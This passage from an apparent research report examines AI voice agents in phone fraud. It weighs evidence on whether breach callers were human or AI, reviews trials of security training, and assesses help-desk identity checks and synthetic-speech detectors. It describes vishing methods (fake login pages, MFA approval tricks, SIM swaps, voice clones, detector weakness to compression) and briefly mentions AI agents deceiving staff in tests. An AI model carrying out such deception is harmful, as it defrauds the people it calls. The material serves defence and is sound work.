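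Randall's article also combines separate threats into one story. It moves from the hedge-fund calls to a survey by the call-security company Mutare, then to a second campaign, which did not involve a voice. In that campaign, criminals imitated Bank of America by e-mail and on a false website to install malicious software. The article ends with a warning that AI tools let hackers target 1,000 organisations at once. It never establishes that AI callers attacked the hedge funds on a large scale, though a reader could easily conclude that they did.

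Another campaign targeted executives' Microsoft 365 accounts. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) summarises what the security company Arctic Wolf observed. The caller claims to be from the company's IT department and guides the executive through what seems to be a routine security update. The executive then visits a fake login page, which captures the password and a token that keeps the user logged in. The criminals then copy files and e-mails for extortion.

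Markovic describes the caller as "a person" and does not mention AI, but this is weak evidence about the voice because "a person" may just be the usual way to describe a caller. It is more useful to know that someone controls the false login page by hand for each victim. Even if software made the calls, the criminals would still need someone working during the attack, so they would save less on labour than in a fully automated fraud.

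The size of the campaign does not show that the callers were software either, because human teams can work on this scale. Arctic Wolf found hundreds of web addresses imitating real companies. If the criminals called 300 companies ten times each, five people making 20 calls a day each could finish in 30 working days. Silent Push found real people making the calls in a separate campaign against more than 100 large organisations.

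Arctic Wolf is also cautious about who is behind the calls. The extortionists have used names including BlackFile, Pink and Cinder, and could be one group that changes its name or several groups that work together. A count of the groups that use human callers or AI would depend on how researchers resolve this.

The table summarises the public evidence on who was speaking in each case.

| Attack | Evidence about the caller | AI voice in the call |
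|---|---|---|
| Odido, 2026 | A voice expert examined a recording | Expert found none |
| Clorox, 2023 | Clorox's complaint quotes recordings | Not alleged |
| More than 100 organisations, 2026 | Silent Push found human callers | None reported |
| Google, Cisco and others | Whittaker's reporting on leading groups | Whittaker says these groups do not use AI |
| Hedge funds, 2026 | News reports | Asserted without evidence |
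| Microsoft 365 accounts, 2026 | Arctic Wolf's description of the method | Not mentioned |

### What is known about criminals using AI voices

Some of the evidence for AI callers comes from criminal products. One is the automated bank-call kit that Group-IB examined. Another is ATHR, a calling service that the security firm Abnormal reported on in April 2026. Investigators would need to trace calls, customers or payments to such products to show how criminals use them.

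Cloned voices have a clearer history of criminal use. Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*, describes a 2025 FBI warning about criminals who impersonated US officials with text messages and AI voice clones. The Hong Kong fraud also relied on a video call with imitations of real people. Neither case required software that could hold a conversation by itself.

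Investigators can also confirm the use of a cloned voice more easily than the use of an AI voice agent. If a familiar voice asks for money, the real person can say afterwards that they never called. An agent that uses a stock voice and claims to be "Mark from IT" imitates no particular person, so the company learns only that no such employee called, not whether the caller was a person or software. Known cases may therefore overstate how common clones are relative to agents.

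The same difficulty applies to reports that an extortion group has used a commercial voice agent. An account with a voice company is good evidence that the group had access to an agent. The account's call logs could show whether the agent spoke to victims, was tested on the group's own members or made no calls. Without those logs, a researcher can't tell how many people the agent deceived.

### Why surveys of AI calls mislead

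Kobie's headline comes from a 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 41% of chief information security officers said their organisation had faced a social engineering attempt involving a telephone call to an employee in the past year. For video calls, the figure was 36%. The headline describes the telephone attempts as AI deepfake voice calls, but the article does not mention AI when it reports this result.

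If Gartner asked about telephone fraud in general, human callers account for some of the 41%, possibly most. If it asked about deepfakes, the answers depend on how security chiefs decided that a voice was fake. The survey also found that 58% had seen vishing or fraudulent text messages, but this does not settle the matter because the figure could include human callers, AI callers and texts.

Even a correct answer would measure how many organisations had received an AI call, not how many calls were AI. Suppose every company receives 200 fraudulent calls a year, and each call independently has a probability $x$ of coming from an AI voice agent. The share of companies that receive at least one AI call is

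$$1-(1-x)^{200}$$

This reaches 41% when $x$ is 0.26%, so 41% of companies could truthfully report an AI call even if people made more than 99% of the calls.

Asking victims about individual calls would not fix this, because they often cannot tell a person from an AI. Let $\pi$ be the true share of scam calls made by AI, and let $H$ and $F$ again be the shares of AI and human callers that people label as AI. The share of all calls that victims label as AI is then

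$$q=\pi H+(1-\pi)F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{q-F}{H-F}$$

In Heiding and colleagues' survey, listeners labelled AI voices as AI about 70% of the time ($H$). They also mislabelled the human voice they recognised most often as AI about 54% of the time ($F$). If real victims were equally suspicious, they would label 54% of scam calls as AI if humans had made them all, and 70% if AI had made them all. Because these figures are only 16 points apart, an error of 5 percentage points in $q$, the share of calls labelled as AI, would change the estimated AI share by about 31 points.

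The result could also be too low, because victims who trust voices more would fail to recognise many AI callers, and people who never realise that a call was fraudulent do not report it. UK Finance's average loss per deepfake scam call also depends on correctly identifying which calls were deepfakes.

Security companies profit from alarm, which is a reason to check their claims. Mutare, for example, published its survey of voice threats in the same week as reports of the hedge-fund calls. But some of these companies' observations can still be reliable. Arctic Wolf also sells security services, yet Markovic's summary of its findings describes the Microsoft 365 campaign without invoking AI to make it sound more frightening.

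Recordings would provide better evidence, but they are rarely public. The Odido and Clorox cases are unusual because outsiders have heard or read parts of the recordings. Both involved customer service or help-desk lines, which are more likely than private mobile phones to record calls. Cases with recordings may therefore overrepresent attacks on companies and miss automated fraud against households.

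### What the breaches reveal about human skill

The Odido caller knew the company's language, made a false login seem like routine support, and ended the conversation without causing alarm. The breach also required good technical work. Someone had prepared the login page, and the group was ready to download the data before Odido could block the account. The person who called Clorox's help desk apparently needed little more than an employee's name and the confidence to keep asking.

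AI agents have already done parts of what the Odido caller did. At DEF CON in 2025, one persuaded a real employee to open a web page and read back an error code. The Odido employee also had to enter a password and a verification code, which are more obviously secret than an error code. An AI agent could use internal terminology if its operators had collected it. Otherwise it might make something up, as ViKing did when it gave a false name for the chief executive.

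These attacks also became known because they succeeded. The same groups may have made hundreds of unsuccessful calls, so we cannot use the breaches to estimate how often skilled people succeed. We cannot compare their success rate with that of AI agents either, because failed AI calls rarely make the news.

There are several possible reasons why no AI voice agent was confirmed in the cases above. Criminals may not use agents against large companies because their human callers already work well, in which case we can infer little about AI's ability. They may have tried agents and failed, which would suggest that human callers are better. Or agents may have succeeded in breaches where nobody kept a recording, which would mean that the threat is greater than it appears.

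A few confirmed human callers do not rule out widespread AI use. Even if investigators chose five attacks at random and found a human caller in every one, the share of AI callers could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The known cases are less informative than a random five because they mostly come from large breaches.

### Incident data that would identify the callers

A random sample of recorded fraudulent calls would give a much better answer if it included failed attempts. Companies that record their help-desk and customer service lines could remove personal details and give recordings of fraudulent calls to an independent laboratory. If AI made 5% of the calls and the laboratory could tell AI callers from human ones without error, a sample of 500 would estimate the share to within about 2 percentage points.

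The laboratory would have to know how often its test was wrong. The 500 calls would include about 25 by AI and 475 by people. A test that was right 95% of the time for both kinds of voice would flag about 24 of the AI calls and wrongly flag about 24 of the human ones. The uncorrected estimate would be almost 10%, about twice the true share. The formula for $\pi$ would correct this if researchers had measured the test's errors on known human and AI calls over ordinary telephone lines. The margin of error would then grow to about 3 points, or more if many of the calls came from the same few campaigns.

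A person may be speaking through a synthetic voice, so the voice alone does not prove that the caller is an AI voice agent. Investigators could match the time of the call and the caller's number to a voice company's logs, which would show whether a language model wrote the replies. Seized messages could provide similar evidence if gang members discussed who was on shift or complained about how the software handled a call.

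Researchers would need a separate sample for household fraud, because most people don't record their calls. Volunteers could let their telephone company record calls from unknown numbers, as far as the law allowed, and researchers could keep only those that proved fraudulent. Cautious people might be more likely to volunteer and to hang up sooner. This would bias estimates of how often callers succeed more than estimates of who is calling, as long as researchers counted every call that lasted long enough to identify the voice.

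## Whether training and warnings protect against AI callers

A warning can make employees harder to deceive by telephone, but in one small workplace experiment the benefit had disappeared after two weeks. Much larger trials of e-mail training found small benefits or none. No published trial appears to have tested whether training staff with simulated AI calls helps them resist later ones.

### A warning that worked for a week

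*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes the Dutch university experiment in which 40% of employees installed software for a stranger. The 48 participants were researchers, from doctoral candidates to associate professors, who worked in one building at the University of Twente. Four bachelor's students made the calls. They told each participant that their computer was sending out spam, offered to fix it in two or three minutes, and asked them to download and run a program.

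Some departments had received a warning one or two weeks earlier. Staff there got a leaflet explaining how scammers operate, how to recognise them and what to do, and a card holder with the text "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

| Group | Installed the software | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 12 of 26 | 46.2% | 29–65% |
| Warned one week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9.1% | 2–38% |
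| Warned two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 28–79% |

With groups of 11, the result would have changed if a few participants had decided differently. The researchers' test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference between the unwarned group and the one-week group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.06. Whole departments also received the warning together, and the participants came from only nine research groups, so differences between departments could explain part of the gap.

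The researchers counted anyone who did not remember the leaflet as unwarned. If the three groups started out equal in size, about ten of the 26 people counted as unwarned had received it. This probably made the warning look more effective, because only people who had paid attention stayed in the warned groups. Simple forgetting can't explain the two-week result, though, since all 11 people in that group said they remembered the material.

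### How warnings fade

The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* summarises a second telephone experiment, which tested people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. Volunteers phoned to warn them about one of two scams. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a false offer of a government grant and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice for $279.

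A warning about the same scam and a warning about a different scam both reduced the number of people who accepted without hesitation. The same-scam warning produced more firm refusals, but it worked at two weeks and not at four. The different-scam warning still worked at four weeks, but it mostly led people to accept with some scepticism, which would still have given a real criminal a chance.

*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullee and Junger, 2020) combined 37 results from 19 experiments involving a total of 23,146 people. It found that intensive training worked better than undemanding training, and that a narrow focus worked better than a broad one. According to Koning and Bullee's later summary in *Cybersecurity on the Move*, the average effect was medium-sized and faded slightly over time, but about one in three interventions had no effect or made people more vulnerable.

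Repeating the training is the obvious way to keep its effect from fading. In an article for CREST, a British centre for security research, Bullée recommends regular training but warns that repeating the same message could be counterproductive. The IRS tests also suggest that one campaign is not enough. Compliance was 35% in the month of an awareness week, but less than three years later it had risen to 60%.

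### Large trials of e-mail training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent trial, in which UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, sent simulated phishing e-mails to 19,789 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked a link saw one of four kinds of lesson, or an error page if they were in the control group.

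Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The story in the e-mail made a much larger difference, with fewer than 2% of people clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 31% clicking on one about vacation policy. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

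One likely reason for the weak effect is that employees spent little time on the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one but didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished a static lesson showed no such advantage, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped.

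*Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar trial with 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. Neither lectures nor lectures with exercises significantly changed how many people clicked or how many reported the e-mail.

These findings may not apply to telephone calls. Someone can click a link in a moment of inattention, whereas the caller in Bullée's study needed participants to follow instructions for several minutes. This gave them more time to remember a rule, but to obey it they had to refuse a person who seemed to be helping them.

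### Training with simulated AI calls

Companies already sell this kind of training. Hoxhunt's *Your Voice is Your Defense* advertises AI voice agents for staff to practise with. KnowBe4's *The Workforce Has a Blind Spot, and It's Ringing* advertises simulated scam calls and a "Vish-prone Percentage" that measures how employees respond. A fall in that percentage wouldn't prove that the training worked, because the later calls might be easier to recognise. For this reason, Ho and colleagues stress the need for an untrained control group.

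The closest controlled experiment used text rather than phone calls. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, assigned 144 older adults in China to one of four groups. Some chatted with a language model that played a scammer, some advised a simulated victim, some watched a scam conversation, and the rest only read about fraud. Those who chatted with the scammer or advised the victim became better at identifying signs of fraud than those who only read. At follow-up, the groups no longer differed.

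In ViKing's role-play study, participants who had been warned disclosed less information to an AI caller. They received the warnings just before the calls, so the study could not show whether the effect would have lasted even a week.

### Which lessons carry over to AI callers

Advice about which requests to refuse, such as never installing software for an unexpected caller, applies whether the caller is a student, a professional criminal or an AI agent. Bullée's leaflet and card holder gave this kind of advice, so there is no obvious reason why they would work less well against AI callers.

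Advice to listen for a robotic voice or a strange accent helps only if the caller has one. It could even make an AI caller that sounds natural more convincing, because employees might take a normal voice as a sign that the call is safe.

Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, tested a short interactive lesson that used messages that appeared to be from the US Social Security Administration. Trained people correctly labelled 8.9 of 12 messages as real or fake, compared with 8.1 in the control group. They also did better with messages that appeared to be from Amazon and the Red Cross, which the lesson had not covered. The lesson did not help with text messages, probably because many of its tips, such as checking the sender's details, applied only to e-mail. The benefit fell from 1.1 messages after about three and a half days to 0.56 after eleven and a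 half.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also found that listeners are bad at recognising AI voices. A short lesson may not help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people spent 12 minutes listening to recordings labelled "human" or "AI" and barely improved. However, their brain responses to the two kinds of speech began to differ, so longer training might achieve more. Training people to spot fake faces seems more promising. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports a benefit that lasted five months, but people can study a picture for as long as they like, unlike a voice on a live call.

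Training can also make people more suspicious of genuine messages. In *Spot the Scam* (2026), both younger and older adults labelled more e-mails as scams after training but were no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 password-reset calls a month, of which two are fraudulent. If training makes staff refuse an extra 10% of all calls, they will stop one more fraud every five months but turn away about 100 more genuine employees every month, and managers would probably tell them to refuse fewer calls. Robb and Wendel's lesson avoided this problem, because it improved recognition of real messages too.

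### Reporting as a separate defence

An employee who reports a suspicious call can protect colleagues whom the attacker has not yet reached. Suppose each person called has a probability $r$ of reporting it, the attacker makes $\lambda$ calls an hour, and the company takes $T$ hours to turn a report into a warning that reaches everyone. In a company of $N$ people, the number the attacker reaches before the warning takes effect is, on average, about

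$$\min\left(N,\ \frac{1}{r} + \lambda T\right)$$

If 8% of the people called at a 100-person company report the call, as in the 2007 IRS test, and the company takes half an hour to issue a warning, one human caller making 12 calls an hour would reach 18 or 19 people before the warning went out. An AI agent that called everyone at once would reach all 100. If 10% of people comply, the human caller would deceive about two employees and the AI agent ten.

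Employees report phishing e-mails quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough to stop an attacker who calls many people at once. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, found that about 10% of reports came within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If an attacker targeted 100 people, the company would probably receive its first report within five minutes. ViKing's scam calls lasted less than two minutes on average, so 100 simultaneous calls could all be over by then. Employees may also take longer to report calls, because they have to end the conversation and work out whom to tell.

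Calling so many people does make discovery almost certain. If people decide independently whether to report a call, then at the 8% reporting rate there is about a 1 in 4,000 chance that nobody reports any of 100 calls. Even a late report helps if the company can cancel stolen passwords before anyone uses them. At Odido, however, the hackers needed less than an hour to take the data. An attacker could also call one person at each of 100 companies. A report would then not protect the other targets unless companies shared it within minutes.

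Few people report phishing e-mails, and the same people tend to do so each time. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 192,840 simulated phishing e-mails sent to staff at a US university. Staff clicked on 12.5% of them and reported 5.6%. Those who had reported one e-mail reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. An attack on a department where nobody habitually reports phishing could therefore go unnoticed.

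Hydari and colleagues also found that clicking on a simulated e-mail and seeing the lesson made people more likely to click next time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Employees may have learned that clicking had no consequences. Lessons that explicitly encouraged reporting largely removed this effect, while lessons that pointed out suspicious features of the e-mail slightly increased it. This finding is a reason to teach staff how to report a call, though the training that Rozema and Davis tested did not increase reporting.

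### The case for training and the question of blame

Supporters of training say that technology will never stop every attack. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that Scott Currie, the security chief at UC San Diego Health, relies on both training and technology. The organisation receives about 30 million e-mails a month, and the magazine estimates that about 15,000 potentially malicious ones could get past even very good filters.

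Research on training in general has also produced more favourable results than the two large e-mail trials. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports an average effect of 0.75 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained person ahead of about 77% of untrained people. But 48 of the studies it covers measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on participants' own reports of what they had done. People's predictions of how they would respond to suspicious calls have been badly wrong before, as in Hofling's study of nurses.

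Rozema and Davis argue that security strategy should rely on technical defences "rather than placing the burden on humans". Cheap AI calls strengthen their argument, because an attacker can call many people and needs to deceive only one. The table uses Bullée's rates for unwarned people and for those warned a week earlier, and assumes that calls are independent and nobody raises the alarm.

| Number of calls | Chance of at least one success, no warning | Chance of at least one success, recent warning |
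|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 61% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

Even an unusually effective warning therefore does little to stop an attacker who can call 50 people, but it helps much more against someone who gets a single attempt, such as a skilled caller targeting one finance worker.

Training can also make a successful fraud look like the employee's failure. KnowBe4's system automatically enrols "high-risk" users in remedial training. Yet in Hydari's data, about three quarters of the clicks on the next e-mail came from people who had not clicked on the previous one. Blaming those who fail could discourage employees from reporting calls, since they may hide a call if they expect punishment. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their jobs.

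The evidence supports giving staff brief, regular practice in refusing and reporting a few specific requests, but not making them the main defence or blaming them when a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

### A trial of training against a changed procedure

A useful trial would compare training with the alternative its critics prefer, a computer system that blocks the requested action until someone completes an identity check. Researchers would randomly assign offices to receive no training, a leaflet, practice with simulated AI calls, or the blocking system without training. The leaflet and the practice calls would teach the same rule and give the same phone number for reports, so comparing them would measure the value of practice.

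AI and human callers would then test the staff after one week, one month and six months. Each employee would receive only one test call, because the test itself could act as training. Researchers would record who complied and how soon someone reported a call. They would also arrange genuine requests, to see how many honest callers the staff turned away.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long e-mail study, divided employees into 30 groups, partly to stop colleagues from warning one another. A telephone trial should let colleagues warn one another, because those warnings are part of the protection, so it should assign whole offices rather than individuals to its groups.

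To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 35% to 25%, the researchers would need about 325 answered calls per condition at each date. If they called ten people in each office and 2% of the variation in results came from differences between offices, they would need about 385. With four conditions and three dates, the total would be roughly 4,600 calls. Testing whether training works less well against AI callers than against human callers would take several times as many.

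If practice still reduced compliance after six months without making staff refuse many genuine callers, employers would have good reason to continue it. If the benefit had gone by then but the blocked system still stopped the calls, an employer who kept training staff but didn't change the procedure would have little reason to blame them.

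## Which identity checks and call procedures still work

The checks most likely to stop an AI caller are those a caller can't pass by talking, such as calling an employee back on a number already on file. Checks based on a caller's knowledge or voice were already failing against human callers, and AI weakens them further. Most of the evidence comes from official advice and reports of real attacks. Controlled tests of the procedures are rare, with one exception being test calls that asked US carriers for SIM swaps.

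AI callers can copy a voice, make many calls at once and answer questions from a file of personal details. A check that works against human callers still works against AI callers if none of these abilities helps them pass it. Keeping the procedure secret offers little protection. The FBI and CISA advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025) describes a criminal group whose members make several calls just to learn what a help desk requires for a password reset, then gather those details and ask for the reset. An AI agent could make the exploratory calls for well under a dollar each.

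### Calling back on a number already on file

A callback to the real employee works regardless of the caller's voice or story, as long as the attacker does not control the employee's telephone. If the request was false, the employee also learns of the attempt.

HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department, recommends callbacks. In the attacks it describes, callers said their phone was broken and persuaded help desks to enrol a new device for logins. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, considers a callback the minimum, according to Steve Alder of the HIPAA Journal. HC3 reports no test of how many attacks a callback stops. The ViKing experiment didn't test this either, because nobody who deferred its requests called a number on file.

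A caller who claims to have a broken phone gives the worker a reason to skip the callback. HC3 warns that a caller may also claim to be too busy to take one. The check therefore works only if the worker refuses every reset without a callback or an equally strong alternative.

Attackers can also take over the number. A callback after the SIM swaps that Princeton's callers obtained would have reached the person who requested the swap. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US digital identity guidelines of July 2025 (SP 800-63-4), advises services to consider signs such as a recent SIM change before sending a code by telephone. The same precaution makes sense before a callback. Help desks also need to protect the number on file. Clorox says that during the attack its help desk changed the number that received an employee's security codes, so a later callback to the new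 one could have reached the hackers.

Callbacks are a modest inconvenience to honest callers. If a help desk handles 1,000 resets a month and each callback takes three minutes, callbacks add 50 hours of work a month. People whose phones really are broken have to wait for another check.

Employees can use the same method when someone calls claiming to be from the help desk. *The call that comes from your own IT desk* (Heaton, 2026) describes criminals who call staff on their personal mobiles and make the real help desk's number appear on the screen. An employee who hangs up and dials the number in the company directory will reach the real help desk, whoever made the first call.

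### Confirming through another channel

An out-of-band check depends on a channel the attacker does not control and an employee who rejects requests they did not make. Company chat may not be a safe channel. The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider often searches a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and e-mail for signs that staff have noticed the intrusion, and frequently joins calls where staff discuss their response.

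A caller can talk an employee into approving a request even when it arrives over a secure channel. Many companies ask employees to confirm a login by tapping a notification on their phone. Attackers send these notifications repeatedly until someone accepts one. Health-ISAC's *Cyber Incidents TLP WHITE* (2026), a warning to health organisations, reports that callers linked to ShinyHunters obtained both login details and such an approval at the security company ReliaQuest in August 2026.

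NIST no longer accepts a check in which the user only compares two codes and taps to approve. The user must instead transfer a secret from one device to the other, for example by typing a number from the login page into the phone. This makes careless approvals less likely, but a caller who has the login page open can read the number to the user. NIST classes all out-of-band authentication as vulnerable to phishing.

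No published test shows how often an AI agent can obtain such an approval, though the winning agent at DEF CON in 2025 completed a similar task. These checks take honest users only a few seconds, so they are still worth having against an attacker who has stolen a password and never speaks to its owner.

### A second approver

A second approver helps only by checking something that the first person did not. Suppose each of two employees would wrongly approve 5% of fraudulent requests. The share that gets past both is

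$$P(\text{both approve}) = P(\text{first approves}) \times P(\text{second approves} \mid \text{first approved})$$

If two approvers would each accept 5% of fraudulent requests and they judge independently, 0.25% of those requests will pass both. If the second approver trusts the first and accepts 80% of the requests the first has approved, 4% will pass, only slightly below the 5% for one approver. The managers who told hesitant employees to go ahead in the 2004 IRS test were second approvers of this kind.

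HC3 suggests that the help desk contact the supervisor of the employee the caller claims to be. This is better than asking another help-desk worker, because the supervisor can speak to the employee directly. But an attacker can prepare the supervisor by calling first about a broken phone. A person working alone would have to call the supervisor and the help desk in turn, while AI agents could make both calls at once, one of them in the employee's cloned voice.

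Honest callers have to wait when the supervisor is on leave or in a meeting. A company can name deputies, though each one is another person the attacker can try to deceive.

### Seeing the employee

Some hospitals require employees to come to the help desk in person for a reset, according to HC3. Alder reports that one large health system adopted this rule after a successful attack. An AI agent cannot appear in person, and a human attacker who did would risk arrest. The rule is hardest for remote staff to follow, since they may live hundreds of miles from an office.

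A video call is easier. Riggi suggests having the employee hold up a government identity document during the call. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff, Steal MFA Tokens*, which summarises Google's 2026 advice, also includes video checks. But the Hong Kong fraud succeeded with a video call full of faked colleagues, so live video is no longer strong evidence by itself. The identity document is also weaker evidence if the help desk has no official record to compare it with.

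### A waiting period for risky changes

Delaying account recovery gives the real account holder time to object, but only if the service also sends them a notice that the attacker cannot intercept. NIST requires services to notify the account holder after every account recovery and to support at least two addresses for such notices. It mentions that recovery may involve "extended waiting times" but does not require a delay.

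The right length for the delay depends on how quickly people read the notice. In a hypothetical example where half of employees see it within four hours, and half of the rest see it in every four hours after that, 16% would have seen it after one hour and 98% after a day. The Odido hackers took the data in less than an hour, so a notice without a delay would probably have come too late.

A full day's delay is hard on someone who cannot work without the account, so companies could reserve it for the most dangerous changes. Ellison and Whitehouse single out accounts with "escalated privileges", which can change other people's access or the company's systems.

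AI callers have no obvious advantage against a delay, because patience and a good voice do not stop the real employee from reading a notice of the request. They could weaken the check indirectly by making so many false requests that employees start to ignore the notices. The check also fails if the employee is on holiday. No trial shows how often delays stop attacks.

### Agreed code words

A code word relies on a secret the impostor does not know. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* sensibly suggested using one, but their suggestion does not show that people remember to ask for the word in a real emergency or refuse to help without it.

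The obvious way around a code word is to claim to have forgotten it, as Princeton's callers did with the carriers' security questions. An attacker could also call the other relative first, in a cloned voice, and ask for the word. A family can make both attacks harder by agreeing that each person will say the word only on calls they made themselves, to a number they already had.

A code word takes a family almost no effort to set up. A company of 50,000 people could not keep one shared word secret for long, and giving each employee a separate word would require a list that help-desk staff could read. NIST describes a similar but stronger safeguard, the saved recovery code, which is long and random and works only once. The service stores it only in scrambled form, so its staff cannot look it up. The employee can still lose the code or read it out to a persuasive caller.

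### Login methods with nothing to read out

NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Passwords and codes from texts or apps fail this test, because a user can read them aloud or type them into a fake page.

Passkeys and physical security keys pass it using the WebAuthn standard. When an employee registers with a website, the device creates a pair of digital keys for that site, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge, and the browser gives the device the web address. The device signs the challenge with the private key for that address, and the website checks the signature. A fake page has a different address, so the device has no matching key and produces nothing the attacker could use on the real site.

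In the Odido attack, a passkey would have given the false page nothing useful, as long as the company had switched off weaker login methods. This holds whether the caller is a person or an AI agent, because the employee has nothing to reveal. The FBI, CISA and Google all recommend this kind of login. The support for it comes mainly from how the standard works, and no trial has tested it with live callers, but that is still stronger support than most call procedures have.

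Attackers can still bypass the login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in 2026 that callers had persuaded support staff to enrol devices the attackers controlled. If a company uses security keys but its help desk replaces them after asking a few questions, attackers can target the help desk instead. The FBI and CISA also describe callers who get employees to run remote-access software, which may let the attacker act from a computer that is already logged in.

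Security keys cost money, and people lose them. NIST encourages services to have users keep at least two ways to log in, which reduces the number of legitimate users who need the help desk.

A company can also allow access only from computers it recognises. At ReliaQuest, the attackers briefly got into a login dashboard, but this restriction stopped them from going further. Health-ISAC says they reached no internal applications or customer systems. This is only one incident, but it shows that this control can work even after a caller has deceived someone.

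### Personal questions

Help desks have long asked callers for details such as a date of birth or an employee number, which works only if strangers don't know the answers. The callers in the HC3 alert gave the last four digits of the employee's Social Security number and a company ID number, which they probably got from professional networking sites and earlier data breaches.

An earlier edition of the US guidelines dropped security questions partly because the answers are often "private but not secret", as NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains. The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), forbids services from using such questions to verify identity. The guidelines are written for online identity services, not company help desks, but the same reasoning applies on the telephone. Clorox's fallback rule, which required a username and the manager's name, would have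 stopped only a caller who had done no research.

Human attackers had already defeated these questions. AI makes it easier to collect answers for thousands of people and use them in thousands of calls. NIST still allows the questions as an additional sign of fraud, which makes sense because a wrong answer can suggest fraud even when a right one doesn't confirm identity. Its rules also require services to keep failed applicants from learning which details were correct. The AT&T representative did the opposite by telling a caller whether each guess was closer, and an AI agent could exploit such help over many calls.

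### Familiar voices, voiceprints and manner

Voice cloning removes most of the protection of recognizing a colleague's voice, at least when a recording of that colleague is available. Managers who speak at public events are the easiest to copy, and staff are least likely to refuse their requests.

Voice biometric software automates the same judgement by comparing the caller's voice with a stored recording and accepting a close enough match. NIST bans voice comparison for logins. Other biometrics must accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but the impostors in that test don't try to imitate anyone. A voice system could pass it and still accept a good clone. However, the NIST volume on first establishing someone's identity still lists voiceprints among the characteristics that services may compare.

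Staff also judge callers by manner, such as hesitation or unusual urgency. Imber's doubts about this defence apply to skilled human callers too, since the Odido caller was friendly and fluent. NIST nevertheless requires services to give fraud-detection training to staff who check identities in person or by video. The two positions are compatible if suspicion can only add checks, so staff should be able to demand a callback when they feel uneasy but not skip one when they feel reassured.

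### What caller-ID authentication proves

Telephone companies in the United States and some other countries use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to combat false caller ID. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's phone company checks it. The highest of the system's three ratings means the caller's phone company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle rating means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network.

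A valid signature is good evidence against a copied number, such as the false help-desk number that Heaton describes. It does not prove who is speaking, that their story is true or that they are human. A criminal could receive the highest rating by renting a real number, as ViKing's operators did, or by taking one over through a SIM swap.

A missing signature is also weak evidence of fraud, because older parts of the telephone network cannot carry one. A company that rejected every unsigned call would reject some honest callers. Authentication is more useful for tracing and blocking numbers after complaints, which raises the cost of mass calling but does little to stop a single careful call.

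### Software that detects synthetic speech

Detectors rely on traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which would be 50% for random guessing. This is the error rate at the setting where the share of real voices wrongly flagged as fake equals the share of fake voices missed.

Compression can remove the traces of synthetic speech that detectors rely on. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a standard detector's error rate on one set of recordings rose from 8.3% for the originals to 10.9% after ordinary compression to 24 kilobits per second, and to 25.1% at about 12 kilobits per second. Mobile calls often use similarly low bit rates but different compression methods, so these figures are only a rough guide to telephone audio.

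Detectors also make more errors on kinds of speech that were missing from their training. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) tested two detectors with error rates of 8% and 9% on a common benchmark. Their error rates were 39% and 43% on speech made with neural codecs, which some new voice systems use to compress and rebuild sound. Retraining on this speech cut the error rates to about 20%, but the retrained detectors then did no better than guessing on the old benchmark.

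Software for detecting AI voices has improved. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.6% for its detector on speech from 17 recent voice systems, compared with 8.1% for the best older detector. The new detector still gives false alarms on short clips of real speech, which is a concern for telephone calls because many answers last only a second or two. None of these rates comes from live calls.

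Even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when AI callers are rare. With $\pi$ again as the share of calls made by AI, and $H$ and $F$ as the shares of AI and human callers that the detector flags, the share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)F}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose a help desk receives 10,000 calls a month and 10 come from AI agents. The table applies three of the published error rates to these calls. The rate in the first row comes from a different detector and different recordings than the other two.

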